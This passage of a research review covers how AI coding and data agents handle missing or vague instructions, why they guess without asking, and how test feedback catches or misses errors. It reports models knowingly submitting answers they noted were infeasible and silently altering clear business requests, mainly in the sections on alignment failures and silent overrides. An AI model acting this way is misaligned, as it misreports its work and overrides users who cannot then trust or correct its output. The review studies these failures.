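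Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task and found 60% of the gaps, but more than half of its questions did not identify a gap. It asked only 2.7 questions per software task. Of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of questions that identified a gap on database tasks and the lowest on software tasks. It asked 4.7 questions per software task, more than any other model, and 28% of them identified a gap.

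Claude also showed the clearest cases of an agent noticing a problem but not acting on it. In some database runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible as given, then submitted an answer anyway, such as an empty result. The researchers report that this happened in 45% of Claude's "alignment" failures, meaning runs in which an agent pursued the wrong objective, made something up or knowingly submitted a bad answer.

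The 45% figure for Claude represents 9 of 20 failures in runs where it had no tool for asking questions. With the tool, the figure was 8 of 20 (40%). The other three models also submitted answers despite evidence that the answers were wrong, in 29% to 35% of their alignment failures with the tool available. Only Claude stated outright that a task was infeasible. A language model assigned these categories, and the samples are small.

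Still, the eight runs show that recognising a gap and asking about it are separate skills. In those runs, Claude could ask and had evidence that its answer was wrong. If Claude already knew that information might be missing, a reminder would not have helped much. These habits can change, since Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions.

### Which gaps go unnoticed

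Programming puzzles make it easier to study noticing on its own, because the model has no files to search. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 puzzles. At every turn, the model had to ask one question or write the program. If its question matched a deleted piece, it received the answer. Otherwise, it was told that there was no ambiguity on that point.

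The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025, as plain language models without tools. Most asked too few questions. The puzzles needed about 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, many of them about things that weren't missing. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason at length before replying reduced its average slightly, to 0.24.

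Models rarely found more than one gap. On puzzles with one gap, the best model asked the right question 30% of the time. On puzzles with two gaps, the best model asked about both 8% of the time. On puzzles with three, almost no model ever found them all.

How often models asked depended heavily on the kind of gap. In the runs without lengthy reasoning, three of the five models asked about two-thirds of the missing units and all of the missing rules on numerical precision. No model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie, and three of the five never asked about the order in which operations should happen. Several models have exactly the same score, so some of these categories probably contain only a handful of cases. The ranking of the categories is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

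Fang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a model has to infer. A missing unit or number of decimal places is a local detail, and a programmer can see where it belongs. An instruction without a tie-breaking rule reads as complete, and a reader notices the gap only by imagining two items with equal scores. The missing constraints in AM-Bench are similar, and agents seldom asked about those either.

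Not every deletion created a real gap. One puzzle asks for "one shortest palindrome" (a string that reads the same in both directions) that begins with a given string. The annotators deleted the worked example, in which ABC becomes ABCBA, and the model then produced ABCCBA without asking anything. But the request still said "shortest", so the model had nothing to ask about and had simply made a programming error. If many of the puzzles are like this, the benchmark understates how well models notice gaps.

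### Are vague words harder than missing ones?

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, conclude that agents struggle most with vague terms. They rewrote 750 programming puzzles in three ways: removing the goal, removing a necessary condition, or replacing a precise term with a loose one, such as changing "sort the list" to "organize the list". They then tested eleven models and coding agents, all told to ask if anything was unclear.

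In one example, three models received an instruction to "organize" a list. GPT-5-Coder asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without asking.

The evidence for the general conclusion is thin. Part of it comes from a test in which GPT-4o wrote programs directly from unclear instructions. It solved 6.7% of puzzles with a vague term, 9.8% with a missing goal and 10.4% with a missing condition, against 89.0% when the instructions were clear. The first three percentages match 11, 16 and 17 puzzles out of 164, so the results for the three types of unclear instructions differ by at most six puzzles. The test also measures how well a model guesses, which is a different skill from noticing that it needs to ask.

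When agents could ask questions over several turns, the kind of gap made little difference. GPT-5-Coder recovered 94–96% of the missing details for all three kinds. No model's results differed by more than about seven percentage points between the three kinds, and some models did best with vague terms. The paper prints identical figures for two different measures, so its more detailed breakdowns are hard to trust.

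GPT-5-Coder's high score on ClarEval is consistent with the low scores in *ClarifyCodeBench*, because many of the gaps in ClarEval are obvious. One example is "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." An agent told to ask about anything unclear should easily notice that this request doesn't say what the function should do.

### Looking before asking

In real software work, the agent also has to decide whether the code already contains the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three settings, using 500 reports of problems in open-source software and models from 2024 and 2025.

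- Full. The agent gets the complete report and cannot ask questions.
- Hidden. The agent gets a shortened report that omits important details, and has no instructions about asking.
- Interaction. The agent gets the shortened report and has to question a simulated user, who has the complete one.

Every model fixed more problems in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden setting, up to 74% more. None fixed as many as in the Full setting, where it had the complete report. In the Interaction setting, Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed about 80% as many problems as it did in the Full setting, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 61% as many.

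These gains come from asking questions, which the agents almost never did without instructions to ask. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the complete or the shortened report, let them decide whether to ask questions, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged asking.

| Model and prompt | Shortened report, didn't ask | Complete report, asked anyway |
|---|---|---|
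| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told it may ask | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking is critical | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, either prompt | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling reports with missing information from complete ones. It made Llama ask about nearly every report, including the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

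Gaps were easier to notice in this test than in real work, because the shortened reports lacked code snippets and error messages that real vague reports often include. The test also counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns, so it provides little evidence about gaps that become apparent later, which are the main focus of HiL-Bench.

Agents that explored the code first asked fewer questions. The two Claude Sonnet models did this and asked roughly four questions per report, mostly about how the software should behave. When Qwen 3 Coder had to ask, it did so immediately, with roughly six questions per report, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. By one measure of how much the answers added to the original text, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder gained nearly the same amount of information.

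In this study, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions in two groups of runs. It fixed 37.94% of problems in the first group and 59.52% in the second, where it also learned from the user which files needed changing. These figures therefore don't compare asking with staying silent. The agent learned which files to change for only 9% of reports, and those reports may have been easier to fix for other reasons.

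Qwen 3 Coder had a lower success rate with the same information, 40.2% instead of 47.6%. Judging from the logs, this may be because the agent didn't use the user's answer. It asked which files to change, and after the user told it, it searched the code for them anyway, as if following a fixed routine.

### Results for newer models

Newer models still miss most gaps when nobody points them out. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reused the puzzles from *ClarifyCodeBench* and added 80 complete puzzles that needed no questions. With a prompt that let it either ask or write the program, GPT-5.5 asked few questions. About 59% of them were on target, but they covered only 15% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, covering 32% of the gaps with 45% of its questions on target. All the models ran at low reasoning effort.

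Putting a model in a coding agent did not solve the problem. Claude Code had an F1 score of 9.6% and OpenHands 10.6%, both running Qwen3.8-27B. Because that model is small, these scores are limited evidence about agents built on the strongest models.

In the same study, researchers had a model list possible questions repeatedly. About four rounds were enough to bring up most of the real gaps, along with many questions that nobody needed to ask. This complicates the idea of "noticing" a gap, because the models could come up with the right question but had no reliable way to pick it out, at least in a single pass.

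Late-2026 models benefit greatly from asking questions when they are required to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client about an incomplete request, then builds the software without further contact. Its instructions require it to clarify important details, so the study doesn't show whether it would ask unprompted.

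The researchers ran two of the models in three conditions. The figures are the share of tasks in which the finished software passed every test.

| Model | No client to ask | Could question the client | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, asking a client questions closed 62% of the gap in success rate between having no client and having full requirements. The figure for GLM-5.3 Flash was 52%. When the nine models in the study could question a client, their success rates ranged from 39% to 67%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest.

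To see whether agents understood the answers, Li, Wang and colleagues copied each agent at the end of the conversation and tested the copy on 512 requirements, about five per task. Of the requirements that the first request left out but the client then fully explained, agents got 2.8–6.4% plainly wrong, depending on the model. For 6.1–7.8% of all requirements, agents described them correctly but built software that failed the matching test.

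Those rates are low for a single requirement, but they add up over a task. If an agent had an independent 7% chance of failing each of five requirements, about 30% of its tasks would contain at least one failure.

An agent that questions the client only at the start may also miss requirements that emerge later. The researchers found that in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later.

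### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in 500,000 sessions of ordinary use from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Cosmic, a software company, writes in a blog post about the study that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.

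These figures are much higher than those in *Ambig-SWE*, where agents asked almost no questions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and Claude Code gives it a tool for doing so. But Claude also stops for reasons other than gaps in the instructions. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%), and requesting passwords or other access (12%).

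Usage data can't show how many gaps the agent did not ask about, because nobody recorded what the instructions lacked. The reasons users interrupted the agent offer a hint, since the most common one, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions must have concerned things the agent could have asked about.

Claude asks for help more often on complex tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also tend to contain more gaps, so an agent that noticed the same small fraction of gaps on every task would still ask more often on complex ones. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that Claude is good at recognising when it needs help.

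## Why agents act when they could ask

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why agents guess instead of asking. Training may reward a lucky guess as much as a question, human raters may prefer an answer over a clarifying question, the task may look so familiar that the agent doesn't notice missing information, and the harness may discourage asking. More than one reason can apply to the same agent.

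### Training that scores only the result

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Trinh and colleagues point out that a score based only on the result gives an agent the same credit for guessing luckily as for asking a question. Such a score also penalises a confident wrong answer no more than any other failure.

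Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of guessing a missing detail correctly. A correct result earns one point, and asking itself earns nothing. The table shows the average score for guessing and asking under three sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers, so a question ends the run | 0.4 | 0 |
| Someone answers, and the agent then succeeds 90% of the time | 0.4 | 0.9 |
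| Nobody answers, and a wrong result costs one point | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0 |

If nobody answers the agent's questions, guessing scores higher on average than asking, even with a 1% chance of being right. A large enough penalty for wrong results reverses this. If the agent has a 40% chance of being right, earns one point for a right result and loses L points for a wrong one, guessing earns 0.4 − 0.6L on average, which is below zero when L is more than two-thirds of a point.

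If someone answers, an agent that asks scores more than twice as high as one that guesses, even though the question itself scores nothing. Scoring only the result therefore discourages questions mainly when there is nobody to answer them or nothing worth asking about. Many coding benchmarks are like this. Trinh and colleagues note that SWE-Bench and its successors supply complete instructions, so an agent that never asks loses nothing. *Your Wish Is My Commit*, a 2026 paper on agents that make needless edits, similarly notes that coding benchmarks mostly reward an agent for resolving an issue and give no credit for leaving code alone when it needs no change.

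An answer key can also reward guessing. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) gives two correct answers to each of 173 ambiguous questions about company filings, one for the reading the user intended and one for a "default" reading that a non-expert might assume. When GPT-4o could consult the filings but not ask questions, it matched the default answer 37.0% of the time and the intended answer 12.1%. It would therefore have scored about three times as high on a benchmark that accepted only the default answer as on one that accepted only the intended answer. A model trained against the default answers would learn to give them.

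The size of that difference depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They discarded any question for which at least two of ten attempts without the clarifying context reached the intended reading, so guessing was bound to do badly. Some of the defaults are also debatable. For "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?", the default is the income of one segment, although many people would assume the question meant the whole company. In a separate check, people who saw only the question and the passage chose the default reading 66% of the time.

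Training on results can teach a model to ask questions if someone answers them. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards a model for a correct final answer and gives extra credit for helpful questions only if that answer is correct. According to the paper, the model learns to seek missing information because answering directly without it fails.

But a model that asks badly may not discover this benefit. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on conversations in which a phrase could refer to more than one thing. An untrained model that could ask questions was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for one that always answered directly. Because questions carried a penalty, its average reward was lower, at 0.486 against 0.584. Training could therefore teach such a model to stop asking before it learns to ask well. One of the study's training methods avoided this problem and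 produced a model that asked in every ambiguous conversation and in none of the clear ones, with an average reward of 0.938.

The evidence that scoring causes today's agents not to ask questions is still indirect. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model for useful questions and it asked better ones, but this reward could help even if scoring wasn't the original cause. A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same incomplete tasks and give only one copy someone to answer its questions. If both copies guessed equally often, the scoring explanation would look weak.

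### Raters who see one reply at a time

Developers also train models on human preferences, usually by having raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. A direct answer can look complete at that point, while the value of a clarifying question depends on what happens after the user responds. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that raters therefore favour answers that assume too much over clarifying questions.

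They tested a different way of ranking replies. A simulated user answered each clarifying question, the model gave its final answer, and the ranking depended on whether the user wanted that answer. For comparison, they ranked the same questions with an existing reward model (a program that predicts preferences) trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well the final answers matched what different users expected.

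| Model | Before preference training | Trained on single-reply preferences | Trained on the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Raters' preferences between single replies poorly predicted which questions would help. But every model in this comparison asked a question every time, so the results don't show that raters prefer answers over questions.

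Another part of the study let the models choose between asking and answering. Training on final answers increased how often Llama 2 asked a question, from 12% of requests to 56%, with smaller increases for the other two models. The study had no matching version trained on single-reply preferences, so it is unclear how much the ranking method mattered. Llama 2 also wasn't much better than chance at telling when a question was ambiguous. Its choices agreed with human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from asking equally often but at random.

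Newer work repeats the conjecture more often than it tests it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) argue that models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity when raters don't reward it, but their experiments measured models' replies, not raters' choices. A direct test would have raters choose between a question and a confident answer to the same ambiguous request, then choose again after seeing the results of each. If raters preferred the question before seeing the results, this explanation would be wrong.

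### Familiar patterns that hide the gap

An agent may also act without asking because nothing seems to be missing from the instruction. If an instruction doesn't specify how to handle a failed connection, for instance, an agent that has seen thousands of programs can use a common method without treating it as a choice.

Trinh and colleagues give this explanation for why agents in HiL-Bench missed more gaps in software than in database work. Exploring the code's many cross-references can also lead an agent to a plausible but wrong implementation. In database tasks, confusing tables and business rules can lead an agent to choose the wrong column.

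The results fit this account for only two of the four models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found a larger share of the gaps in database tasks than in software tasks. The two GPT models did the opposite, although familiarity with engineering practice should have hindered them too. The two sets of gaps also differed in ways other than familiarity, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

A better experiment would keep the same gap in the instructions and vary how familiar the rest of the task looked. If familiarity keeps agents from noticing the gap, they should ask about it more often when the task looks unfamiliar. This explanation would be wrong if agents noticed the gap equally often in both settings, or if they routinely noticed gaps in familiar tasks and decided not to mention them.

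### Ambiguity that models recognise but don't mention

Su and Cardie tested that second possibility with 1,000 short factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who was the president?" has no single answer without a year. They asked ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, either to answer the questions or to say whether they were ambiguous.

Most models correctly identified a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60–80%, when judging whether questions were ambiguous. But when responding to questions, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

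The gap between judging and answering doesn't prove that the models detected the ambiguity while they were answering. A person can read "last quarter" without noticing a second meaning, and still see both meanings when asked whether the phrase is ambiguous. The 60–80% figure also overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity, because many of them labelled clear questions ambiguous too. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would identify 100% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 tended to label questions clear instead, and identified only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones.

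Code models can also act on information that they are able to identify as wrong. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave five models a wrong diagnosis of a programming error and asked them to fix the program. The models did worse than when they worked from their own reasoning. Yet when asked whether the diagnosis identified the real cause, they overwhelmingly answered that it did not.

Some researchers look inside the model instead of asking it. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a fact about the input, such as whether a question is ambiguous, from the model's internal activity. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) used probes to find small sets of neurons carrying this information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. As a stronger test, the researchers also altered those neurons' activity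 to see whether the model's behaviour would change.

Researchers disagree about how much models know beyond what they express. One October 2026 paper is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The answer matters a lot in practice for an agent that guesses. If the agent has registered the ambiguity, changing its incentives may be enough to make it ask, but otherwise it must first learn to look for other interpretations of its instructions.

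### Harnesses and prompts that discourage questions

In a basic agent loop, asking a question ends the agent's turn, and in an automated job there may be nobody to reply. Companies that deploy chatbots also often put an instruction such as "always answer the question" in the prompt.

Product design can also encourage agents to act without asking, since people tire of approving actions. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, which was one reason for introducing a mode that interrupts them less often. A permission request differs from a clarification request, but a harness designed to minimize all interruptions may discourage both.

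A harness can also give a project's rules extra force. Many coding projects contain a file of standing instructions for agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code introduces this file with a statement that its contents override any default behaviour and that "you MUST follow them exactly as written." Codex places the file inside a tag named INSTRUCTIONS. The code reaches the model only as tool output. If the file contains an old rule to finish without asking, the agent may follow it even after circumstances change.

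The available comparisons give mixed support to the idea that the harness is the main cause, and the model clearly matters as well. If the harness were the main cause, the same model should behave very differently in different harnesses, and different models should behave much alike in the same one. Ji and colleagues found that agents in different harnesses held back in different ways, such as asking, refusing or putting off the work. But in HiL-Bench, all four models ran in the same harness with the same tool for asking, and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked over six times as many questions per database task as GPT-5.3-Codex.

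*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark that runs each model in five harnesses, tested whether agents obey added instructions about how to behave. Rules about when to ask and when to proceed were among those agents broke most often, and instructions specific to one harness did not change the overall pattern. But GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the rules about clarification and assumptions. Whether such a model asks may depend largely on its prompt.

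Other experiments show that prompts change the behavior of some models but not others. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that simple prompts could push a model either towards shorter conversations or towards better identifying what the user meant.

Gupta's *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* tested four models on 400 prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical, with and without an instruction about clarification. The models gave a substantive answer when they should have asked, refused or deferred in 58.0% to 98.8% of cases. The instruction reduced the rate only for GPT-4.1-mini. This counts against the idea that agents guess only because nobody told them to ask, although a longer or more specific instruction might have worked better.

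### When going ahead is the better choice

An agent is often right to go ahead without asking, although guessing is a fault under all four explanations. The missing fact may be in a file, an earlier message or the code itself, and an agent that finds it saves the user an interruption. In MultiVerse, the agent never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts at conversational tasks, and some of those attempts solved the task. HiL-Bench can't show how often going ahead works, because it leaves out gaps that an agent could fill by searching or guessing.

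A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) argues that a good question asks for information that affects the result and that the user can realistically supply. A user who reports a fault in an app may know what they clicked but not which function failed. The researchers trained a small model on these two criteria, and it matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

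Asking a good question helps only if the agent can use the answer. In FinInteract, more than 80% of the models' clarifying questions addressed the right kind of ambiguity, but being able to ask did not improve accuracy for 11 of the 16 models. GPT-5's accuracy was 20.2% when it could choose whether to ask, 1.5% when it had to ask four rounds of questions, and 95.4% when it was given the intended interpretation from the start.

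Part of this difficulty arises because the simulated user could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". If a question has k equally likely readings, an agent needs about log₂ k well-chosen yes-or-no questions to identify the right one, so four readings take two questions. The average in FinInteract was 2.2, so four rounds should have been enough for many of the questions. The fall to 1.5% suggests that GPT-5 was poor at combining the replies. An agent with that weakness has a good reason to avoid asking, but its user would still be better off if it learned to ask well.

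The case for exploring instead of asking is weaker when an agent has searched and still has several candidates, because the search hasn't settled which one the user meant. In UnderSpecBench, agents given the vaguest descriptions of a target often picked an object anyway, and fewer than one in ten of their actions were safe successes.

Searching can make an agent overconfident. When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages also made the models more likely to call a question clear, and didn't help them recognise the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest the models took the presence of a passage as a sign that the question was answerable. In the revenue example, the agent finds a table of monthly figures and can calculate an average from it, but the table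 doesn't show which months the manager wants.

### Silent changes to clear instructions

Even when the instruction is clear, a model can also replace what the user wanted with something else. In *I Know Better Than You* (2 December 2026), AlShikh gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a personnel policy or updating an internal programming interface. A model could write what the user requested or set out any suggested changes separately. AlShikh counted a silent override if the model weakened or altered the request without flagging the change.

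Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, and the highest of them was Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8%. The gap was among the widest in human resources (66.7% for the two Claude models and 5.1% for the rest) and legal work (70.8% and 19.9%).

AlShikh is co-founder and chief technology officer of WRITER, which sells its own language models to businesses and so competes with Anthropic. For that reason, an independent replication would be useful, especially because the result depends on judging whether a change weakens a request or is an acceptable way to carry it out. Each model had one scheduled attempt at each request, so the study can't show how consistently a model repeats an override. The requests were for drafts and code through a programming interface, so the rates may not apply to agents that use tools over many steps.

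When AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of the overrides, they admitted substituting their own judgement in 75.4% of cases. These admissions add little to the evidence, for the same reason that the PocketOS agent's explanation of the deletion adds little. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, a post about users who accuse Claude of secretly sabotaging their projects, Breunig (2026) argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. The drafts are better evidence, because anyone can compare them with the requests.

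Breunig also describes a hidden change made by the developer. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 stated that safeguards invisible to the user would limit the model's effectiveness at some AI research work. Anthropic reversed the decision after criticism. Under that policy, users could not have prevented weaker work by writing clearer requests.

The override results suggest that models make silent substitutions even when instructions are clear. A model's expectations about how a contract or policy should read may override an explicit instruction, much as the financial agent in FinRetrieval looked up a calendar quarter despite the word "fiscal". Training may instead have made the model cautious about legal and medical risk, and AlShikh's figures don't show which explanation, if either, is right. In either case, the model had nothing to clarify, and the user would discover the change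 only by checking the draft against the request.

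## How terminal feedback helps coding agents, and where it fails

Code is easier to check than a contract because running it exposes many mistakes before anyone reads it. Someone has to read the contract to find a clause that a model quietly weakened. Running the code helps a coding agent only if the mistake shows up in the terminal output and the agent acts on it.

### From a command to a correction

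Suppose a user asks an agent to add "a 10% discount on orders over $100" to an online shop. The shop advertises the discount for orders of $100 or more, so the user wants an order of exactly $100 to qualify, but the agent takes "over $100" literally. The work might go like this.

1. The agent edits the code and runs the shop's tests.
2. The test program prints its results as output and any problems as error text, then returns an exit code (0 means success).
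3. The error text identifies an undefined name, `totl`, on line 12.
4. The agent corrects the spelling to `total` and runs the tests again.
5. One test fails. A $150 order should cost $135, but the code charges $150. The agent sees that it calculated the discount without subtracting it, and fixes that too.
6. All the tests pass, and the agent tells the user that the discount works.

The terminal exposed two mistakes, and the agent fixed both. The third is still there, because no test covers an order of exactly $100.

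| Signal | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A result that is empty, or far from what the agent expected | A wrong result that looks plausible |
| Error text | A misspelled name, a missing file, a program that isn't installed | A valid command that acts on the wrong file |
| Exit code | A command that could not finish its work | A command that finished the wrong work, or a failure earlier in a chain of commands |
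| Test results | Behaviour that differs from the result written in the test | Behaviour that no test covers, or that a test gets wrong |

Error text and exit codes mostly show whether the computer could carry out a command. Output helps if the agent knows roughly what the right result looks like. A test compares the program's behaviour with an expected result that a person or an agent wrote down. A good test can come close to checking for what the user wants, but the other signals seldom do.

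### Output and error text

An error message usually describes the immediate problem accurately, but the agent still has to work out the cause. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried eight times to run a set of tests with a standard command that could not find them. The errors showed that the command was wrong but not what to use instead. The agent then switched to the project's own test program, and all 31 tests passed.

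An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate message. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. The agent entered a line that created the folder and then, only if that worked, used `sudo`, which runs commands with an administrator's rights, to create a group of users. `sudo` wasn't installed, so the terminal returned "sudo: not found".

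The message was evidence that the agent had just created the folder, since the second half of the line would not have run otherwise. The agent instead concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, so it built a substitute elsewhere. It then checked the permissions there, which were correct even though the folder was in the wrong place.

### When a failed command returns success

Agents often shorten long output to save space in the prompt, commonly by passing it to `tail`, a program that keeps only the last lines. When one command passes its output to another, the terminal normally returns the exit code of the last command, so if the tests fail but `tail` succeeds, the exit code is 0.

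Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, found this happening in a real project. Its tests had moved to another folder in July 2026, but the test command in its instructions for agents still named the old one. They planted eight bugs in the project and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each fix every bug five times, for a total of 80 runs with the outdated command.

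In 64 of the 80 runs, the agent made at least one test call that ran no tests, and Claude Code did not flag any of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. An agent that looked only at the exit code would have concluded that the tests had passed.

The terminal output let agents recover in most of these runs. In every Sonnet run, it included a notice that the folder did not exist and that no tests had run. Haiku often discarded the error text, but it usually found the right folder too. Agents fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, the same number as with a corrected command. The main effect of the wrong command was extra work, about two more tool calls per run for Sonnet. No agent corrected the instructions, so the next agent to follow them would have the same problem.

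### What happens without feedback

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much feedback helps by comparing agents with and without it. Seven models ran in Claude Code on the same 60 tasks in both conditions. Each task was to find an input that would make a program take a particular path through its code. In one condition, a verifier reported how close each attempt came. In the other, the agents had to work from the code alone.

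| | With a verifier | Without a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target function (the right part of the code) | 75.2% | 62.6% |
| Passed, among trials that reached it | 48.4% | 30.8% |
| Passed, among all trials | 36.4% | 19.3% |

The last row is the product of the first two. Feedback helped agents find the right part of the code and then get the details right, so the overall pass rate nearly doubled. Without feedback, an agent could stop at a nearly correct solution without realising it was wrong.

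All seven models improved with the verifier, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 8.3% to 35.0%, and Qwen3.8-Max from 50.0% to 55.0%. Each model tried each task once per condition, so Qwen3.8-Max's gain is only three tasks and could be due to chance.

Ordinary test runs seem to help much less. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 bugs from SWE-bench, with and without permission to run the code. For Claude Code and Codex, using models from 2025, the ban lowered the share of bugs fixed by only 1.25 percentage points on average. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the ban. When the researchers blocked the test commands for 100 of the bugs, Claude Code fixed 63% of them, compared with 67% when it could run anything. Neither difference was statistically significant.

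The quality of the feedback probably explains part of the contrast. The verifier in SWE-Test measured progress towards the exact goal, whereas the agents fixing bugs chose their own tests. Lin and colleagues looked at bugs that an agent failed to fix both when it ran code and when it didn't. Among the runs where the agent tested its work, at least one test passed in 65 of 80 for Claude Code and all 52 for Codex. These counts include any passing test, even one with little connection to the bug.

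The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. Many of the bugs were simple enough to fix in a single edit after reading the code. The bugs are also public, so the models may have seen some of the solutions in training. The small effect in this study therefore doesn't mean agents can do without feedback on harder or less familiar work.

### A test has to encode the intention

In the discount example, a test that checks whether an order of exactly $100 costs $90 would expose the agent's mistake. But if the agent writes the test, the test will probably check for $100, because that is how the agent understood the request. The code will then pass, even though both the code and the test are wrong. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) states the general rule that "a test checks behavior that has been encoded."

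A test can also pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an example in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Programs often hold text in memory before passing it on, and a "flush" sends it on immediately. An agent had to fix a part of Django where requesting a flush had no effect. Its patch made the program flush automatically after every piece of text, but explicit requests still had no effect.

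The test wrote some text, requested a flush, wrote more text, and checked whether a flush had happened at any point, so the automatic flushes were enough to pass it. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before the explicit request, the patch failed. The patch also introduced a crash when the destination for the text didn't support flushing.

Weak tests are a broader problem when agents write their own. *SWE Atlas* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to test a function that processes email, then replaced the whole function with a line that returned zero. GPT-5.4's tests still passed because it had chosen a case with nothing to process, where zero was the right answer.

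Repeating the work doesn't necessarily help either. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had GPT-5 attempt 50 bugs five times each. On 19 of them, it submitted a wrong patch every time. The wrong patches for the same bug resembled each other, which suggests that GPT-5 kept misreading the problem in the same way. Telling it to write and run a failing test before editing the code barely changed the share of successful runs (44.4% to 44.0%), though the number of bugs with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16.

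Newer models have the same difficulty. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 73 software features that they had to build in stages. The agents could write and run their own tests, but the researchers kept a separate set hidden. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The rate for all stages was 50.4%, so a pass on the agent's own tests was little evidence that the code was right.

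Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every listed requirement and passed, but the code failed the hidden tests. The agents had tested the required features but expected the wrong results. Incomplete instructions don't explain most of these failures. For the first result the agent got wrong, the instructions stated the correct answer explicitly in 34 stages and implied it in another 12. In the remaining 14, it followed from the existing code.

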